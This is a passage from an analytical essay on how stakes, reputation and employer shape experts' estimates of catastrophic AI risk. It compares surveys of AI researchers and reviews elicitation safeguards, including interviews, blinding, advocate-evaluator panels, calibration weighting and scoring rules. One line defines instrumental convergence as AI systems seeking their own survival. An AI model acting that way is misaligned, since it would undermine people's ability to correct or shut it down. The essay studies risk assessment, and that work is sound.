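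It is less clear what Nanda and Hubinger stood to lose by speaking. Hubinger's job exists because AI might be dangerous, so a high estimate makes his work look more important, even if it is awkward for his employer, Anthropic. It may not have been very awkward. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes a reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Under a leader who says that, an employee who put the risk at one in a million might feel more out of place than one who gave a high estimate.

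Sincere people can also make the same mistake, especially if they work in the same offices and read the same internal documents. Those who speak out are not a random sample. Palisade works on AI safety and had little reason to seek out employees who weren't worried, and 24 worried sources are a tiny fraction of the staff of two large companies. Only surveys can show whether people with different employers give different answers on average.

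Nanda and Hubinger gave one figure for everything AI might do, and Coxon mostly described what his colleagues believed, so none of these insiders was estimating an individual node either. An employee can sincerely estimate a 10% chance of extinction from AI in general and still be too optimistic about the safeguards on next month's release.

### Looking competent and getting noticed

Experts also care about how their estimates affect their reputations. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who want to be seen as able. In the model, able managers tend to agree because they all see the same real information, while less able managers see only noise, so agreement looks like a sign of ability.

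Suppose half of all experts are able and receive the same clue about whether a risk is high or low, while each of the others in effect tosses a coin. If everyone reports honestly, an observer who hears a second expert agree with the first should put the chance that the second is able at 60%. If they disagree, the chance is 33%. An expert who cares about reputation is therefore tempted to repeat the first answer, whatever the clue suggests. Once observers expect such copying, agreement leaves their estimate at 50%, but disagreement still lowers it to 33%.

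In the original model, observers eventually learn the outcome, so a dissenter who turns out to be right can recover their reputation. With most catastrophic AI risks, observers may never learn the outcome, so a cautious expert has even less reason to dissent.

Experts concerned about their reputation have reason to stay close to the consensus among people whose opinion they value. A 10% chance of extinction may sound moderate at an AI safety conference and absurd in an economics department, so the same concern could raise one person's estimate and lower another's. Nanda and Hubinger both settled on 10% as a minimum. They may have reached it separately, or 10% may have become the respectable number for people who are seriously worried.

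*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed that forecasters competing for a single prize, by contrast, exaggerate how far they differ from the consensus. For example, ten forecasters might all privately expect 50 major AI-assisted cyberattacks next year, with a prize for whoever comes closest. If all ten say 50, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one says 80, that forecaster wins if the number exceeds 65. If there is a 20% chance of that, exaggerating doubles the forecaster's chance of winning.

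Public attention resembles such a prize, since a probability of 99% or 0.01% makes a better headline than 7%. Unlike a headline, though, the contest in the model still rewards accuracy. Someone who gives an extreme estimate of a distant catastrophe can enjoy the attention for years before events could prove the estimate wrong.

Changing a published estimate is embarrassing. An expert who published 1% and now believes 10% must either admit they were wrong by a factor of ten or explain what new evidence justifies the change. It is easier to find reasons why the old figure still holds, or to move to 2% and stop there. A columnist who has told readers that AI won't kill them faces the same embarrassment as a researcher who has told them it might. This seems to weaken Alexander's point about company leaders a little. They may repeat their old warnings because they still believe them, but after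 so many years it would also be awkward to stop.

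## Do AI risk estimates differ by employer, field and prior commitment?

Surveys can reach people who, unlike Nanda and Hubinger, would never volunteer an estimate in public. So far, AI researchers in industry and universities have given similar estimates of catastrophic risk, while people who work on AI safety have tended to be far more worried, and no survey has established why.

### Safety researchers and everyone else

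In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people answered (38%), and 27 of them named their employer. The mean answer was about 40% and the median was 30%.

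The five people from MIRI averaged 80%, and the respondents from OpenAI averaged about 21%. MIRI's high figure is unsurprising given the institute's purpose and the people it attracts. But those five people had a limited effect on the overall average, which is still about 35% without them.

Around the same time, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked 75 researchers a similar question, many of them from the same organisations, and got an average of 23% and a median of 10%. Their question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have made their figures higher than Bensinger's. Only one of their respondents named MIRI as an employer, but that doesn't explain the gap, because the people in Bensinger's survey who named other employers still had a median of 26%.

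The question format may have contributed. Bensinger left a blank for the answer, while Carlier and his co-authors offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make a low answer seem normal. Bensinger also suspected that some people gave him higher figures because they knew he thought the risk was high.

He also overestimated concern in his own field, predicting that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of permanent, drastic harm from unsolved safety problems. Of the 19 respondents who came closest to that description, 11 (58%) put the chance above 10%.

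*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared safety researchers with other AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who responded rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

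| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

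Agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.7 points lower among safety researchers than among academics, and only 0.3 points lower among academics than among people in industry. Industry respondents were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, which would not be expected from company interests alone.

The groups were tiny, though. All nine averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh and all nine for industry are multiples of one-fourteenth, as they would be with seven and fourteen respondents. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which Field also belonged to. The gap between them and everyone else is probably too large to be chance, but seven people, mostly from one programme, can't represent safety researchers in general.

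### Industry and academia

The best evidence on employers comes from the research organisation AI Impacts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. In October 2023, 2,778 responded, 15% of those the invitation reached. The survey asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% among people in industry and also among academics.

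Two groups can have the same median even when one tends to give higher estimates, because many people answer in round numbers. Suppose 30% of academics and 30% of industry researchers put the risk at exactly 5%. If 45% of academics and 25% of industry researchers give higher estimates, and the rest give lower ones, both medians are still 5%.

Industry respondents were slightly more hopeful than academics about the benefits of AI. Grace and colleagues asked people to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The median for the best outcome was 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia, while the median for the worst was 5% in both groups. Answers varied more by where respondents had studied than by employer. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction, twice the median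 for those with a first degree from Europe or North America.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, also found only modest differences. Their team at University College London emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in mid-2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. Respondents at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as we would expect if commercial interests influenced their views. But they were about as likely as others to agree that most people don't understand those risks. And 43% of them, compared with 47% of academics, thought AI companies should need explicit permission before training on someone's text or images, a rule that would be costly for the industry.

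These comparisons do not separate out the staff of companies building the most advanced models, who have the largest stakes. Someone who applies machine learning at a bank and an engineer at OpenAI both count as industry. The nearest thing to a count of worried insiders is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. The signatories say there is a real risk that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it, and they ask the US government to support tools for pacing its development. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

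However, a petition doesn't count the people who disagree with it. Even if every signatory had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only 22% of the 5,300 people it employed in November. The signatories also asked for a way to slow the whole field, which would cost their employers less than slowing down alone.

### Who answers

Most people ignore surveys, so the results could be wrong if those who answer have unusual views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read AI Impacts' survey questions and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the survey's 5% median would be too high.

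AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that this happened on a large scale. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and every participant could claim $50. About 15% of people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but extinction did not come up until the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The median was also 5% among people who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who therefore had little reason to take part out of conviction.

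AI Impacts inferred from a small informal poll that perhaps 10% of non-respondents didn't answer because of their opinions. Suppose that is right, that all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and that the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered. Then about 47% of everyone who received the invitation would give a figure below 5%, and the median would not change. If 16% of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions, the median would drop below 5%.

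Grace and colleagues also looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. This could skew the results, because company staff who avoid surveys about AI's future may differ from those who answer them.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not respond to the survey invitation because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She guessed that the survey would attract more junior people, and she was partly right, as authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. But seniority barely affected the answers. 56% of participants with over 10,000 citations gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all participants.

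The UCL survey is more exposed to this problem. It offered no payment, and O'Donovan and colleagues analysed replies from about 4% of the people they invited. They assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer.

### Who asks, and how they ask

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI safety, funded AI Impacts. Critics quoted by Scientific American suspect that funders like these influenced how the survey presented existential risk. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that such work is easy to fund, so there is little to gain from pleasing anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. That is a good answer to the charge of shaping results to please funders, but people who already think extinction is an important topic may still write more questions about it.

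Dietterich's most specific complaint was that some questions told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which makes the answers conditional probabilities. A researcher who thinks such machines have a 20% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of causing disaster if they do, would put the overall risk from them at 1%. But the questions that mentioned extinction directly did not include the assumption, and their median answers were 5%, 5% and 10%.

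The UCL team objected to asking for probabilities, arguing that this hides the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' views. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, which the team presented as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers. But this result doesn't show that researchers think the risk is negligible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

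The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the replies. They used 51 categories, with separate ones for existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these come to as much as 12%, more than the largest category, malicious use (10.6%). Not all of those answers were about catastrophe, and merging other categories would also produce larger totals. But a team with different interests could have reported a different main result from the same replies.

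When both teams gave respondents a list of possible harms, the results were similar. Misinformation ranked at or near the top each time, and 86% of AI Impacts' respondents said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two teams disagree more about what to emphasise than about what researchers believe.

A gap between two groups' estimates means little unless both answered the same question, because small changes in wording can matter far more than the respondent's employer. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending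 on whether respondents had first seen the odds of some unlikely events.

Organisers can also change the meaning of a result when they report it. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The institute first presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report in November 2025 after readers objected, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

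Sponsors with a known position have backed other surveys. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports urgent concern among 111 national security experts about catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, was its partner and supporter. The result fits the sponsor's position, but the experts might have given the same answers under a different sponsor.

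Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two questions differ, and a person can support a slowdown because of job losses without expecting a catastrophe.

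### Selection, information and motive

Two groups of experts could give different estimates for three reasons. The first is selection, where people's views lead them to the job. The second is information, where the job teaches them something that changes their estimates. The third is motive, where a stake in the answer changes their estimates. Each could make safety researchers' estimates high and company employees' estimates low, and more than one can apply at once.

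The differences between fields favour the explanation that experts disagree because they have different information. The least worried respondents knew least about AI safety, and 63% of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. But the worry may have come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers also knew somewhat less about practical machine learning than the other respondents did, so a sceptic could attribute their worry to a lack of knowledge too.

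Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. More thought may improve an estimate, but the researchers point out that people may also think about AI's effects because they are concerned.

Different beliefs about the speed of progress may explain part of the gap without any bias. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts implied that a deadly AI catastrophe was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Two people who agree on the risk at each speed could therefore give very different overall estimates because they expect different speeds. The UCL results fit this idea, since about 5% of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared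 with 1% of those who did not.

Optimists and pessimists in the institute's study agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of the world's population. A modeller can learn more from people's reasons for their views on this single step than from their overall risk estimates.

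### How to tell the explanations apart

Following people as they change jobs would help to separate selection from the effects of having a stake and of learning on the job. Suppose a panel of academics estimates the same risk every year. Those who will later join an AI company average 4%, and those who will stay in universities average 6%. Nobody has moved yet, so the gap must come from selection or from whatever else already differed between the groups. If the joiners' average then falls to 2% within a year of moving, something about the new job is responsible. If it returns to 4% after they leave, a stake is the likelier cause of the drop, since they would not have forgotten what they learned. People who kept their shares after leaving would be a poor test of this, because they would still have a stake.

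No published survey of AI experts appears to have done this, and real departures are hard to interpret. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought the race between companies was dangerous, so his views caused the move. Other people with similar worries stay. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote two days before Coxon's announcement that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd once one grasps the stakes. He remained in his post. Better evidence would come from people who changed employer for reasons unrelated to risk, such as the sale of their company to a larger one.

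To test motive more directly, researchers could ask a random half of company employees about their job and shares just before they estimate a risk, and ask the other half about something neutral, such as their university degree. The two halves would, on average, have the same knowledge and reasons for joining, so a difference in their estimates would suggest that their financial stake or loyalty had influenced them. AI Impacts already assigns different wordings at random and could add this with little extra work. Nobody seems to have tried it on AI experts. If the reminder made no difference, employees might still have a bias, built up over years, that a reminder could not strengthen.

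Experiments can also test how information affects estimates. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read, three of them warnings about technology, and asked for the same ratings before and after. The sample included only seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry, too few to show whether the groups reacted differently. A larger version could give company staff and outsiders the same confidential test results. If their estimates converged, the gap between them was probably due to missing information.

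Resolved forecasting questions provide a different kind of evidence because they show who was right, though not always why. For example, if company leaders turned out to have forecast AI progress more accurately than outsiders, that result alone might not explain their accuracy.

The leaders could have been better informed, since they can see unreleased models and their own sales figures. They could also have been biased, since forecasts of rapid progress attract investors, and this bias could have made their forecasts more accurate. Suppose a benchmark score turns out to be 90. A disinterested expert predicted 70, while a company leader privately expected 75 but announced 94 to impress investors. The leader's public forecast is closer by 16 points, but only 5 of those points come from knowing more. If progress had been slow, the same exaggeration would have made the leader's forecast less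 accurate.

A good record of predicting progress would also be weak evidence that insiders judge danger well, because their interests can favor a high estimate of one and a low estimate of the other. No one can yet score the long-range risk estimates either. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%, and events so far are compatible with both figures.

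A fairer test of insiders would use risk questions that resolve quickly. Before each release, a developer's staff and a panel of outsiders with the same documents could estimate how many days it will take someone to get past the new model's safeguards, or how many serious incidents users will report in the first six months. After twenty or thirty releases, researchers could check whether the staff were more accurate and whether their mistakes tended to favour their employer.

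## Which steps in an elicitation protocol guard against motivated estimates?

Most steps in a typical elicitation protocol target cognitive errors such as overconfidence, and few researchers have tested whether they also restrain experts who have a stake in the answer. In 2015, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt described testing remedies for motivational bias as a virtually unexplored field. The only remedy they knew had been tested was paying experts for accuracy, and the results were mixed. Official guidance has a similar emphasis. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's general handbook is *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024). In a report on a small trial of the handbook, the commission gives "cognitive and social biases" as examples of what the process should reduce.

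The table shows what each safeguard can plausibly do. The entries are judgments based on how the steps work, because direct evidence is thin.

| Step | Cognitive error | Deliberate misstatement | Unconscious slant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview about stakes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Hiding the threshold | No | Partly | Partly |
| Separating advocates from evaluators | Partly | Partly | Partly |
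| Questions with known answers | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Private first estimates | Partly | Only if the motive is reputation | No |
| Written reasons | Partly | Partly | Yes, if experts must argue against themselves |
| Hypothetical bets | Partly | Rarely | No |
| Payment for accuracy | Partly | Yes, if it outweighs the stake | No |
| Peer prediction | No | Yes, if it outweighs the stake | No |

### The opening interview

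The Stanford Research Institute's protocol starts with a conversation about what the expert stands to gain or lose. Stael von Holstein and Matheson suggest asking why the organisers chose this person, how the person's past forecasts turned out and how others might misuse the answer. In one example, an expert estimating the cost of a new weapon system expects to lead the programme and win promotion, and so has a reason to estimate low. In another, a manager admits, "I purposely forecast high", because coming in under budget looks good at review time. A disclosure form might list the same job for both people, but the interview shows that the first would probably estimate too low and the second too high.

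The interviewer then tries to weaken the motive. Some experts fear that their bosses will treat a forecast as a promise, so the interviewer explains that a range of probabilities is not a commitment. The decision-maker can confirm in person that nobody will use the answer to judge the expert's performance. The interviewer also keeps detailed notes that others can review. If the expert still seems to slant the answers, the interviewer can rearrange the questions so that it isn't obvious which answer would serve the motive. Stael von Holstein and Matheson would disqualify an expert only when this fails.

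These reassurances can remove a stake that the elicitation creates, such as the fear of missing a target, but not an employee's shares or a campaigner's commitment to a cause. An expert who means to mislead can also deny having any interest in the answer, and one who is unconsciously biased doesn't know of any bias to disclose. Even the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment who knew that their role had affected them greatly underestimated the effect.

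The interview protocol was developed through years of consulting work rather than controlled trials of each step. Stael von Holstein and Matheson also concede that an interviewer who detects a bias needs more information to tell whether it is motivational or cognitive.

### Hiding the threshold

Rearranging the questions to hide from experts which answer would serve their interests is an early form of blinding. In an AI risk model, the threshold that the final number has to meet may be the most useful thing to hide.

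In the five-node example, the starting estimates gave a 0.6% yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack, and the developer had promised not to release an AI model if that chance was above 0.5%. An expert who knows the limit and the other estimates can get below it by lowering each node's probability by 4%, since 0.6% × 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.49%. A node at 50% would fall to 48%, a change that a reviewer is unlikely to question. An expert who didn't know the limit would have to guess how much to cut, and a larger cut is easier to notice.

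Experts who don't know the risk threshold for a decision can still tell which way to shade their estimates. An employee who wants a release knows that a lower estimate helps, and a campaigner who wants a delay knows that a higher one does. Many thresholds are also public, because they appear in developers' published safety policies or in laws. Someone has to set the threshold in advance and keep it secret, because anyone who chooses it after seeing the estimates can tailor it to the result.

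Organisers can also hide which AI model the question is about. Murray and colleagues asked about a theoretical AI model, defined by the hardest benchmark task it could complete, and repeated each question for about five levels of difficulty. They did this so that their risk model would still work for future systems, but it also means that an expert who wants to help a particular product has to guess which answer will apply to it. The guess may not be hard, because anyone in the field could look up published benchmark results. At the time of the study, the best published result on Cybench, one of its two benchmarks, was 55% of tasks completed.

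Murrie and colleagues' experiment indirectly supports blinding, since forensic experts who did not know which side had hired them could not have favoured that side. Withholding a company's name could similarly protect an outside consultant's estimate of the risk from its AI model. It would do little to protect estimates by the company's own staff, who would probably recognise the model.

Blinding experts to the purpose of their estimates can make them less cooperative. Stael von Holstein and Matheson therefore advise interviewers to be ready to explain why a quantity matters to the decision. Another option is to give each expert only a few of the model's nodes, so that nobody can steer the overall result. Murray and colleagues instead kept the same experts for the whole model, because estimating one node helps people estimate the others.

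### Advocates and evaluators

Organisers can also accept that some experts will argue for a view, and have other people make the final judgment. The US nuclear regulator uses this approach to assess earthquake hazards.

In the 1980s two large studies estimated earthquake hazards at nuclear plants in the eastern United States, one by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the other by the electricity industry's research institute. The industry's average estimates were much lower, as a sceptic might have predicted. But the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which examined the disagreement, blamed much of it on how the studies had collected and combined expert judgments. One expert on ground shaking had greatly raised the Livermore average.

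The committee's answer, published in 1997, became known as the SSHAC process. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) gives the regulator's later guidance. The process assigns experts to different roles. Proponents defend a particular model in a workshop. Resource experts supply data without taking a side. Evaluators question both groups, weigh all the defensible views, including ones they reject, and build a distribution that covers them. A separate panel of reviewers watches from the start and can object to the procedure as well as the reasoning.

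Evaluators weight each model by the arguments for it, not by how many proponents defend it. If three proponents defend versions of the same model and one defends a rival, the evaluators can still give the rival half the weight, provided they can justify it to the reviewers. This limits the effect of a proponent's stake in the result, because proponents can influence the estimate only through arguments that the evaluators accept. In adversarial collaboration, by contrast, the rivals themselves agree on a test.

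Spamann's experiment offers some support for dividing the roles, since the law students who played the judge were less one-sided than those who played advocates. But the advocates remained biased after their role ended. This is a concern in small fields, where one person may have to serve as a proponent in one session and an evaluator in another. A seismologist who has spent a career defending a model may keep defending it when asked to evaluate it.

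In an AI elicitation, the engineers who built a safeguard could argue that it works, and the testers who broke earlier versions could argue that it doesn't. People with no stake in the release would then estimate the node. Such people are hard to find, since nearly everyone who knows enough about AI risk has some interest in the answer. Whoever appoints the evaluators can also bias the result without influencing any single estimate. A full SSHAC study can take years, whereas a developer may need an estimate for a release only weeks away.

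### Questions with known answers

Before experts answer the real questions, organisers can test them on questions whose answers are already known. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for using the results to weight experts' estimates.

Each expert gives three figures for every test question: a median, a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose there are ten questions. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values, with five on each side of the medians, scores about 0.55. Another expert, who tends to overestimate, scores about 0.006 because four true values fall below the low figures, three between the low figures and the medians, two between the medians and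 the high figures, and one above the high figure.

Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow, and therefore how informative, the expert's ranges are. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off, often 0.05, get no weight, so the overestimating expert would drop out of the average. In tests on questions held back from the scoring, performance-weighted panels have usually done better than equally weighted ones.

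Weighting experts by their answers to test questions mainly guards against cognitive error. An expert who habitually exaggerates will lose influence, but one who exaggerates only when something is at stake can answer the test questions honestly, and has a reason to do well on them because good answers earn more weight. Suppose a panellist who believes a risk is 10% reports 5%. In a panel of nine with equal weights, this lowers the average by about 0.6 percentage points. If excellent test answers had earned that panellist 40% of the weight, it would lower the average by 2 points.

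Test questions would reveal more about motive if they involved the same interest as the real ones. For example, organisers could ask a developer's staff how long the safeguards on several earlier AI models lasted before someone got past them, provided the staff didn't already know the answers. If the staff were accurate about rival companies' safeguards but too optimistic about their own, the organisers would have some evidence of bias.

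Murray and colleagues used simple calibration exercises to familiarise experts with probabilities, but didn't weight them by performance. Their simulation draws on each expert equally often. This prevents a skilful expert with a stake in the outcome from gaining extra influence, but it also gives poorly calibrated experts as much influence as well-calibrated ones.

### First estimates, reasons and revisions

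SaferAI collected its estimates with the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a version of the Delphi method. Each expert first studies the question and makes an estimate alone. The organisers then show the panel everyone's estimates, normally without names, and hold a discussion. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates.

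Answering alone prevents experts from anchoring on a colleague's number. Anonymity weakens one motive, the wish to look competent. The experts in Scharfstein and Stein's model would have no reason to copy each other if nobody could tell who disagreed. Anonymity also makes it safer for junior employees to contradict senior ones. But it may be hard to preserve in a field as small as AI risk, where people can recognise each other's favourite arguments. It also doesn't reduce bias from owning shares or supporting a cause, and it spares experts embarrassment when they shade their estimates.

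Discussion can spread one expert's bias to the rest of the group. Suppose eight experts say 10% and one, who has a stake, says 1%, for an average of 9%. If the eight politely move a quarter of the way towards the outlier, who doesn't move, the average falls to 7%. The eight might be right to move, since the outlier may know something they don't. Organisers should keep the estimates from before and after the discussion and look at who moved and why.

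Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe an alternative from a large nuclear risk study. The experts met to discuss their approaches but not their probabilities, then an interviewer questioned each one separately. The group saw the results and discussed disagreements only after these interviews, and the interviewer could question experts again if necessary. The organisers averaged the final distributions instead of asking for consensus, so nobody had to give way to a stubborn colleague.

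To reduce overconfidence, IDEA also asks experts a four-part question: their lowest plausible value, highest plausible value, best guess, and confidence that the truth lies in the range. The ranges might also help an analyst notice when an expert has a stake in the answer. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group, and found correlations from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Someone who is far from everyone else and very sure may have private knowledge, have a stake in the answer, or simply be overconfident, so the pattern is a reason to ask the expert questions rather than discard the estimate.

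Murray and colleagues also required experts to explain their estimates in writing, and had superforecasters question those explanations in the discussion. Written reasons make it harder to defend a number invented for convenience, and they help reviewers tell bias from misunderstanding. One of the SaferAI experts gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for a world without useful AI, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

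But people with a stake are often good at finding reasons, and both sides can find plenty in ambiguous evidence. The litigation experiments suggest it is better to ask people for the weaknesses in their own case. When Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked students to list these, the gap between the two sides' predictions fell by almost 80%.

Stael von Holstein and Matheson included a similar exercise in the Stanford protocol to counter anchoring and unstated assumptions. The interviewer asks the expert to imagine that an extreme outcome has already happened and to explain how. An engineer who puts the chance of a safeguard failing at 1% would have to describe a believable failure, and a campaigner who puts it at 90% would have to describe how the safeguard held. Of the steps here, making experts argue against their own estimate has the best experimental support as a remedy for unconscious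 bias, although the evidence comes from students negotiating over a lawsuit.

### Hypothetical bets

Once an expert has given a median, the analyst can test it by offering two imaginary bets with the same prize, one that pays if the true value is above the median and one that pays if it is below. An expert who believes the stated median should have no preference between the bets. According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, most experts strongly prefer one, and the analyst can then easily persuade them to adjust the median until they have no preference. For example, if an expert gives a median of $0.8 million for the damage from a ransomware attack but would much rather bet on a higher figure, the stated median is too low.

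The Stanford interviewers also used bets to obtain probabilities. They showed the expert a wheel with an adjustable orange sector and offered a choice between winning $1,000 if the wheel stopped on orange and winning it if the event happened. They adjusted the sector until the expert had no preference, then took the orange share of the wheel as the expert's probability.

In a sample interview, a manager estimates sales of a new product. When the interviewer asks him to consider a bet on sales below 800 units, he objects that the company would never approve the project with a target that low. The interviewer then asks him to imagine that he has been promoted to another part of the company and is only watching. The manager now puts the chance of sales below 800 at about 20%. The exchange shows how a bet can separate what someone expects from what they need to say. The interview is only an illustration,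 though, and the manager in it cooperates.

A determined expert can easily pass this test because no money changes hands. Someone who believes 10% but reported 5% only has to claim indifference between the two bets when the orange sector covers 5% of the wheel. The test also misses unconscious bias, because an expert who has it would be sincerely indifferent. Bets are therefore most useful for catching careless answers and people who haven't noticed that they are quoting a target instead of a forecast.

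### Paying for accuracy

Real payments can make a false report costly. Under a proper scoring rule, an expert with no other interest does best by reporting their true probability. The most common one charges the expert in proportion to the squared error. If the expert reports a probability r, the charge is k(1 − r)² if the event happens and kr² if it doesn't, where k sets the size of the payments. For an expert who believes the probability is p, the expected charge is

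p × k(1 − r)² + (1 − p) × kr² = k(r − p)² + kp(1 − p)

The expert can't change the last term. The other term is smallest when r = p, so honesty is the best policy.

Now suppose the expert also gains from a low estimate, at a rate of b for each unit by which the report is lower. Leaving out the parts that don't depend on the report, the expert wants to maximise

−k(r − p)² − br

The slope of this expression is −2k(r − p) − b. It is zero when

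r = p − b/(2k)

An expert who gains from a low estimate does best by reporting p − b/(2k), or zero if that is negative. If p is 0.10 and b/k is 0.10, the expert reports 0.05, half of what they believe. An expert who gains from a high estimate adds b/(2k) to p instead, and reports 1 if the sum is greater than 1.

A small amount of money can produce this result. Let k be $1,000 and b be $100, so that the expert gains $1 for each percentage point they take off the estimate. Reporting 5% instead of 10% earns the expert $5 and raises the expected charge by only $2.50. Small departures from an honest estimate cost almost nothing, a property that decision analysts call a flat maximum. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt see it as the main reason for the mixed evidence on scoring rules.

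Larger payments would help, but they would have to be very large to match some financial stakes in AI. The average Anthropic employee held about $44 million in shares at the flotation price. Suppose lowering a reported risk by one percentage point raised the value of that holding by a thousandth of 1%, or $440. Then b would be $44,000, and k would have to be $2.2 million to limit the shading to one point. If the employee reported 10% and the event happened, the charge would be almost $1.8 million. Stael von Holstein and Matheson raised a similar doubt in 1978, writing that motivational bias usually comes from much stronger rewards within the expert's own organisation.

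The choice of scoring rule matters for small probabilities. Under squared error, a given stake lowers the report by the same number of percentage points whatever the expert believes, so the stake that turns 10% into 5% turns 3% into zero. A logarithmic rule imposes a penalty of k × ln(1/r) if the event happens and k × ln(1/(1 − r)) if it doesn't. With b/k still at 0.10, an expert who believes 10% would report about 9.2%, and one who believes 3% would report about 2.7%. Nobody would report zero, because the penalty if the event happens grows without limit as the report approaches zero. But few experts would agree to an unlimited penalty, and a 9% reduction at every node still compounds over a long chain.

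All of this concerns people who knowingly misreport their beliefs. The advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment still disagreed widely despite a $3 reward for accuracy, which may have been too small to matter. A larger reward might make people think harder, but it can't make them report a belief they don't have.

### Events that may never resolve

A scoring rule works only if someone eventually learns whether the event happened. If there is a chance q that this will occur, the expected charge shrinks in proportion, and the best report becomes

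r = p − b/(2qk)

With p and b/k both at 0.10, an expert who is sure that someone will check the answer reports 5%. If the chance of a check is only 50%, the same expert reports 0%.

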